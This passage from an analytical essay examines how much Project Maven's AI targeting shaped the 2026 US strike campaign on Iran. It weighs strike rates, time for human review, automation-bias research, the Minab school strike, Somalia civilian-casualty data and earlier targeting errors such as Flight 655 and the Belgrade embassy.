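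The United States could not repeat its first day of strikes because its weapon stocks were limited. CSIS's *The 850 Tomahawks Launched in Operation Epic Fury* reports that the navy fired more than 850 Tomahawk missiles in four weeks, the most in any campaign. Stars and Stripes (2026) gives 802 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and 288 for the 1991 Gulf War. Hitting 1,000 targets a day with $3.5 million missiles would cost $3.5 billion a day. Using $100,000 bombs would cost $100 million a day, but only if aircraft could safely get close enough to drop them.

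Guided weapons explain much of the difference from 1991. According to the Mitchell Institute (2021), nearly a thousand aircraft took part in the first day of the 1991 campaign, but it opened with strikes on only 150 targets. Less than 10 per cent of the bombs dropped in that war were laser-guided, so crews often needed many bombs to be sure of hitting one building. By 2003, before Maven existed, a single aircraft could hit several buildings in one flight.

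The size of the force mattered too. Central Command had been using Maven in strikes for over a year when it ran the 2025 campaign against the Houthis in Yemen, yet American forces struck only a little over 1,000 targets in 52 days, or about 20 a day. Israel had its AI targeting tools in June 2025 and struck 900 targets in Iran in 12 days, or 75 a day. In 2026 the United States sent more than 50,000 troops and two aircraft carriers against Iran, a much larger country than Yemen with many more military sites. Maven may have been useful in both American campaigns, but the Yemen campaign shows that having it was not enough to produce a high rate of strikes.

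Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), by an international relations scholar and former naval intelligence officer, argues that digital systems are "only as good as the organizations that use them". On this view, the United States could use AI effectively in Iran only because it had spent decades building networks and training people. Another military that bought the same software would probably not get the same result.

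### Where AI may have made a difference

The view that AI played a limited role is weakest for dynamic targets. American forces struck more than 4,000 of these in 38 days, over 100 a day, with no ground army to report enemy positions. They had to use aircraft, satellites and intercepted signals to find missile launchers and moving vehicles in a country almost four times the size of Iraq, which is the kind of work object detection is meant for.

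It is hard to say how much this improved on 2003. Government Executive reports about 156 missions against suspected leadership, terrorist and weapons targets that year, plus 686 aircraft that switched to mobile targets in flight. That is about 27 a day, roughly a quarter of the Iran rate. But *Coalition aircraft flew more than 1,500 sorties over Iraq* (Garamone, 2003) describes a single day with over 800 strike sorties, of which only 200 were against planned targets and the other 600 or so were against "emerging targets". The two counts must use different categories, and many of the 600 probably supported troops on the ground.

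On a panel reported in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, Jack Shanahan, a former director of Project Maven, called it "a fair question" how much of Maven's work is AI and how much is ordinary data fusion. Steven Feldstein, another panelist, said that over 13,000 strikes had taken place "with AI assistance". No official has said that AI assisted every strike, and "assistance" is as vague as Stanley's "leveraged".

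Three kinds of record would help to separate AI from the other explanations:

- **Target files:** when did each target enter the list, and did an analyst or a piece of software propose it? If software found most of the 4,000 dynamic targets before any person noticed them, AI was important to almost a third of the campaign.
- **Flight logs:** did aircraft return with unused bombs because they had no target? If so, faster targeting would have increased the pace. If approved targets were waiting for aircraft, it would not have.
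- **Staff numbers:** how many people did the targeting work, and for how many hours? A headquarters that kept up this pace with a tenth of the staff used in 2003 would owe a lot to its software, even if it struck no more targets per day.

Staff numbers may matter most for deciding whether the Iran campaign depended on AI. In the 2003 campaign, people with older tools sustained a high rate of strikes, but that doesn't show that the much smaller staff claimed for Maven could have done so with the same tools. The Pentagon has not published how many people worked on targeting for Iran.

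### What the strikes achieved

According to The Washington Institute, Cooper says the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power outside its borders. He told the Senate in May that the objectives were to wreck Iran's ballistic missile, drone and naval capabilities. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reports that he also put the damage to Iran's defence industry at 90 per cent.

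There is evidence that the early strikes worked. Within days of the first attack, the Pentagon said that Iran's missile launches had fallen by 86 per cent and its drone launches by 73 per cent. A faster kill chain should help to catch mobile launchers, so AI may have contributed. CSIS suggests other reasons for the drop. The killing of commanders may have disrupted Iran's orders, and Iran may have been saving its missiles and hiding its launchers.

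Estimates of the lasting damage differ widely. The Washington Post reported in May on a confidential CIA assessment that Iran still had about three-quarters or more of its mobile launchers and missile stocks. Cooper told senators that the published numbers were "not accurate". Also in May, according to PBS, President Trump said that 82 per cent of Iran's missiles were gone, which contradicts the CIA assessment if both refer to the same missiles. Air Force Times' *Iran military threat is diminished but not eliminated, CENTCOM chief says* (2026) quotes Cooper as saying that Iran kept "a very moderate, if not small, capability" to strike its neighbours. Weeks later, Iran fired missiles at three Gulf states.

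Cooper's claim may still be true of the three objectives he listed, since he said only that each capability was "significantly degraded". But Iran did not need most of its missiles or navy to threaten shipping. By August, as PBS reported, the Strait of Hormuz had become one of Washington's main concerns, and Iran could still attack ships there with drones.

The number of targets struck was a poor guide to progress. On 11 March, when more than half of the 13,000 targets had yet to be struck, Trump told Axios (2026) that there was "practically nothing left to target". Either he was badly mistaken or he thought the remaining targets hardly mattered, in which case thousands of later strikes added much less than their share of the total.

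In July the United States bombed the area around the strait for two weeks. Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) reports, citing two unnamed sources, that Cooper then recommended stopping because the campaign had reached the limit of its effectiveness. He said the strikes had significantly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships, but that forces had already hit most of the designated targets. Axios makes clear that these were targets for the campaign around the strait only, though O'Connor presents them as the targets for all of Iran. Cooper also said that 20 per cent of the targets designated for Operation Epic Fury had never been struck.

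If the 13,000 targets struck were the other 80 per cent, about 3,250 remained. If the 4,000 dynamic targets were never on the original list, the number was closer to 2,250. In either case the United States still had targets in Iran, but after two weeks it had nearly run out of useful ones around the strait, despite a system that could supposedly process 5,000 a day. Finding targets faster with software does not increase the number of launchers and radars. EurAsian Times' *U.S. Draws Up New Iran "Hit List"* (2026) reports that by May planners' targets included hardened underground sites and scattered mobile launchers, which would be much harder to find and destroy.

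Other shortages had nothing to do with targeting. According to Axios, Gen. Caine privately warned Trump and Hegseth that the United States might not have enough air defence interceptors to protect its forces and allies.

Feldstein's criticism that leaders confused speed and scale with victory fits the events of 2026, but the problem is older than AI. Jon Bateman, who worked at the Pentagon, told Manson that the Pentagon had put too much faith in numbers such as body counts in many past wars. O'Connor likewise compares Cooper's shortage of targets with remarks by American leaders during the wars in Korea and Afghanistan.

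AI could make this old mistake more tempting by making it easier to raise target totals. Showing that it did so in Iran would require evidence that Trump or his commanders started or prolonged the war because they expected the software to deliver a quick win. Feldstein doesn't provide any. Hegseth and Trump often quoted large numbers, but they could have done the same with the totals from 2003.

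## How much people still decided, and where it went wrong

Nobody has produced evidence that software ordered a strike on Iran, so Adm. Cooper's assurance that people make the final decisions is probably true. But his critics mostly complain that officers approved targets without the time or information to judge them. Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that the windows for reviewing intelligence are "exceedingly small" and that "mistakes will be made".

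The two claims are compatible. Cooper was talking about who gives the order, and Feldstein about how much that person can know.

The distinction also matters for international law. In November, governments at a UN conference on conventional weapons were deciding whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty would not cover Maven, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Intercept. The UN definition requires one system both to select a target and to strike it. A system that only proposes targets would fall outside the treaty, no matter how little people checked those targets.

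### Eighty-six seconds or 72 minutes

One officer reviewing the first day's 1,000 targets in turn over 24 hours would have had 86 seconds for each. Fifty teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes for each. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets, so the number of strikes is consistent with either careful review or almost none.

Staff also did much of the review before the war. Albergotti reports that military lawyers scrutinise the standing target list, and that reviewers would have checked the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours. Those last checks may have been hurried. A Bloomberg investigation, cited in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), found that staff had far less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts.

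Adding teams doesn't help much if a few three-star commanders must approve every file. If five of them had split the first day's list and read it that day, each would have had about seven minutes per target. They may instead have approved most of the list in advance, spending an hour on one difficult target and a few seconds on each airfield.

Dynamic targets are harder to review in advance. American forces struck about 105 a day, or about two for each of 50 teams. That average is a poor guide to the time available for the hardest decisions, because a launcher that has just fired may drive off within minutes, and several may appear at once.

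Software logs could settle much of this by showing when each reviewer opened a file, what else they looked at, when they approved it and how often they rejected a target. But a low rejection rate could mean either careless reviewers or a good list. Airport security uses a better test, in which software inserts a picture of a gun into the X-ray of a harmless bag and managers count how many the screeners miss. A military could plant false targets in the same way during an exercise. Approval would be a real check if reviewers caught 95 out of 100, but a formality if they caught five, even with 72 minutes per target. No such results are public for Maven.

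### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Some had a computer aid that told them when a gauge needed attention. The researchers told them that the gauges were always accurate but the aid could be wrong.

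Sometimes the aid gave no alert when it should have. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of these events, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. At other times the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. The debate about AI targeting is mostly about obeying bad advice, but missing a problem because no alarm went off may be just as dangerous.

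Expertise only partly protects people from following an AI's mistakes. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

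In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn used a more military task, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

None of these people were choosing bombing targets, and a targeting officer has procedures and colleagues that a student lacks. But the students could check gauges that were always right, while an officer reviewing a target may have only the database that the software's recommendation came from. Officers can also skip checks because their superiors permit it, as Israeli officers said of Lavender, and then the problem lies in the orders rather than in the officers' psychology.

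### The school in Minab

The deadliest known strike of the war hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school on the first morning of the war. The school was in Minab, a town about 26 kilometres from the Strait of Hormuz, and stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that the building had once been part of the base. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers, and others came from local families.

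There were visible signs that the building's use had changed. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images in which a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. According to Bloomberg, a 2018 image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

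Saturday is a school day in Iran. When staff heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40, they phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools were closing. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the strike came at about 10:45, when many children were still waiting. Ten minutes before he heard the explosions, one father who had just fetched his son offered two young relatives a lift home, but they told him that their own father was on his way.

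Reports give different death tolls. Iranian officials gave an early figure of at least 175, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165, and Iranian state media settled on 168. Airwars later spent months identifying victims and named 157 of the dead: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults. It puts the total between 157 and 168. O'Connor's November figure of 156 is probably slightly too low, since Airwars has named 157.

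A UN fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). These figures match Airwars' exactly, so the mission may have used the same names. The mission found that two American cruise missiles had hit the school and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

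### The unpublished inquiry

Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial American inquiry had found US forces likely responsible for the school strike, as Stewart and Ali (2026) recall in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In late June President Trump still said, "I don't think it was us."

A general from outside Central Command led the formal investigation and submitted a first version of the report in April, according to members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent. Cooper promised in May to publish an unclassified version, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also described this plan. The elections took place on 3 November, and the Pentagon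 had still not released the report when O'Connor wrote later that month. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in under a month after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

Outsiders therefore know about the causes only from unnamed officials. These officials agree that the target database still listed the school as a military site, and that an analyst's 2019 note about the change never reached the database.

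Staff reviewed the site several more times after that. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter signed by 25 Democrats cites reports that none of these reviews updated the database, and an undated U.S. Senate letter to Hegseth says staff kept revalidating the school as a target. The repeated reviews would have added little if they all relied on the same old record.

The age of the photographs doesn't fully explain the mistake. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the military used seven-year-old imagery. That would date it to about 2019, a year after a commercial satellite photographed the playground. The military's picture may have been less clear or taken from a different angle. More likely, nobody was looking for a school, because the file listed the building as navy property.

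American doctrine includes another safeguard, an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether anyone vetted the Minab target.

The other safeguard is the no-strike list of places such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's civilian protection centre in 2024, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. The centre was working to update the list, but Hegseth's staff cuts stopped that work.

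NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that Central Command had only one person assigned to reducing civilian casualties. Such staff help draw up no-strike lists, tell planners where civilians are concentrated, and suggest smaller weapons. Bloomberg found that no civilian-harm specialist had reviewed the Minab site. Current and former staff told ProPublica that it is impossible to know whether a larger team would have prevented civilian deaths in Iran.

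### Whether AI contributed

The case against blaming AI came first, in March, when Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists. The compound was a fixed site, so planners didn't need AI to find it.

In September, Bloomberg reported a different account from people involved in the internal review. They said Maven had included the site in its recommendations for the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. Some had reportedly expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the school.

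Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on this point, because its sources were close to the inquiry, while many of Albergotti's were describing how targeting normally works. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", is an overstatement. The Pentagon has published no findings, and Bloomberg's sources blamed old intelligence and staff cuts as well as AI.

Both accounts trace the error to a record that people had failed to correct, but they disagree about whether Maven made the error harder to catch. Without Maven, planners might well have struck the school anyway, because it was already on file as a naval building. But if staff checked less because they thought the software was checking for them, they made the same kind of error as the students who stopped watching their gauges.

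The 25 senators, however, cite a claim that the system contained warnings about dated intelligence and that people ignored them for "expediency". If that is right, those people disregarded the software rather than trusting it too much. Both mistakes could have happened if the warnings and recommendations were in different systems, or if different people were responsible. A record of what appeared on the reviewers' screens would show which mistake they made.

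Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that Palantir could have built such a check earlier, though it doesn't prove that the lack of one caused the strike.

David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision on Minab. Nothing in Bloomberg's account contradicts this. The evidence so far suggests that the original error was human and that AI made it easier to overlook.

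### Somalia before and after Maven

One strike cannot show whether AI generally raises or lowers civilian deaths. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) tried to find out by comparing Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny gives the totals, which can be used to calculate the deaths per strike.

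| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

About 35 of the 54 extra civilian deaths correspond to the increase in strikes, and about 19 to the increase in deaths per strike. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

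The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but this is weak evidence of a real increase. With so few strikes, a difference this large would appear by chance roughly one time in four even if the underlying rate had stayed the same.

Other things also changed in 2017. The Trump administration declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The military also relied more on private contractors. The looser rules could easily explain both the extra strikes and the extra deaths per strike.

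It is also unclear how many of the 153 strikes used Maven. Operators in Somalia disconnected the first version soon after it arrived, so some strikes in the second period probably did not use it. The Intercept acknowledges that it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

The records also have limits. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the data from before 2019, so the people doing the counting changed partway through the second period. The same page gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007, fewer than the 104 in Shabibi's two periods, presumably because his analysis includes strikes with a weaker link to American forces.

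The military's own count of civilian casualties is too low to be useful. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command acknowledged only two from more than a decade of operations in Somalia.

Shabibi's numbers support his conclusion that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but they don't show that Maven increased it. Maven could have saved some lives while looser rules caused more deaths than it prevented.

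### Tools to prevent civilian deaths

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the Minab strike is a better argument for the idea than the company's word. Albergotti writes that an internet search could have revealed the school, and that Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings. Software can run that search for every target on a list, which people under pressure usually won't do.

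Albergotti compares AI targeting to self-driving cars, which may have terrible accidents and still crash less often than human drivers. The comparison is reasonable, but testing it requires the equivalent of an accident rate, and nobody has published civilian deaths per strike for similar strikes with and without AI.

Some targeting experts have proposed automatically checking target lists against public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder. If such a program had flagged one in 20 of the first day's 1,000 targets, a dozen people could have reviewed the 50 flagged sites in a little over four hours, at an hour per site. The program should send doubtful sites to a person rather than delete them, because otherwise Iran could protect a missile depot by listing it online as a school.

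Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features like this, so they don't get them. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and AI that copies existing military tasks can repeat the same errors faster. The Minab strike fits this description. Palantir added its check for inconsistent intelligence only after the strike, so the check doesn't contradict Lewis.

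Lewis also argues that checking the results matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. Central Command did badly on that measure. Cooper told senators in May that there was one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions, according to The Intercept (2026). An official told The Intercept to expect hundreds of cases from Iran, and said that the command's only civilian-harm specialist had not yet finished those from Yemen. If so, the count is low because the military had examined so little, and it doesn't show that few civilians were harmed.

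The Pentagon's civilian protection centre was developing an AI assistant to speed up its work, according to an unreleased report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). In the same period, the centre cut most of its staff and scrapped a records database. An assistant may help the remaining staff write assessments faster, but it can't replace missing records.

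### Flight 655 and the embassy in Belgrade

American forces had made errors much like these long before they had Maven. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had no AI in the modern sense, but its Aegis combat system tracked aircraft automatically. Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the US Navy's investigation found that crew members reported it descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter would. The captain fired about seven minutes after the plane took off.

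Automation bias cannot explain why the crew shot down the airliner. The computer was right, but they believed one another instead, so telling officers to trust machines less would not have saved the plane. That advice might have saved the school at Minab, where, on Bloomberg's account, people accepted a record that was wrong.

The captain of the Vincennes was also fighting Iranian boats and thought his ship was under air attack. But the building in Minab threatened nobody and had been on file for years. The people reviewing it were short of time only because their superiors had decided when to attack and how many targets to hit on the first day.

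The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 is a closer match for Minab. American planners meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong address for it, and the bombs killed three people at the embassy. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the databases used to check targets did not have the embassy's correct location, and that nobody in the review had caught the mistake. An intelligence officer who doubted the target had raised concerns before the strike but failed to stop it.

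By Tenet's account, this was the only target the CIA proposed in that war, so the error did not come from having too many targets to check. An old database, an unheeded warning and a review that missed the error were all present 27 years before Minab. The new element in 2026 seems to be that some staff expected software to catch the error.
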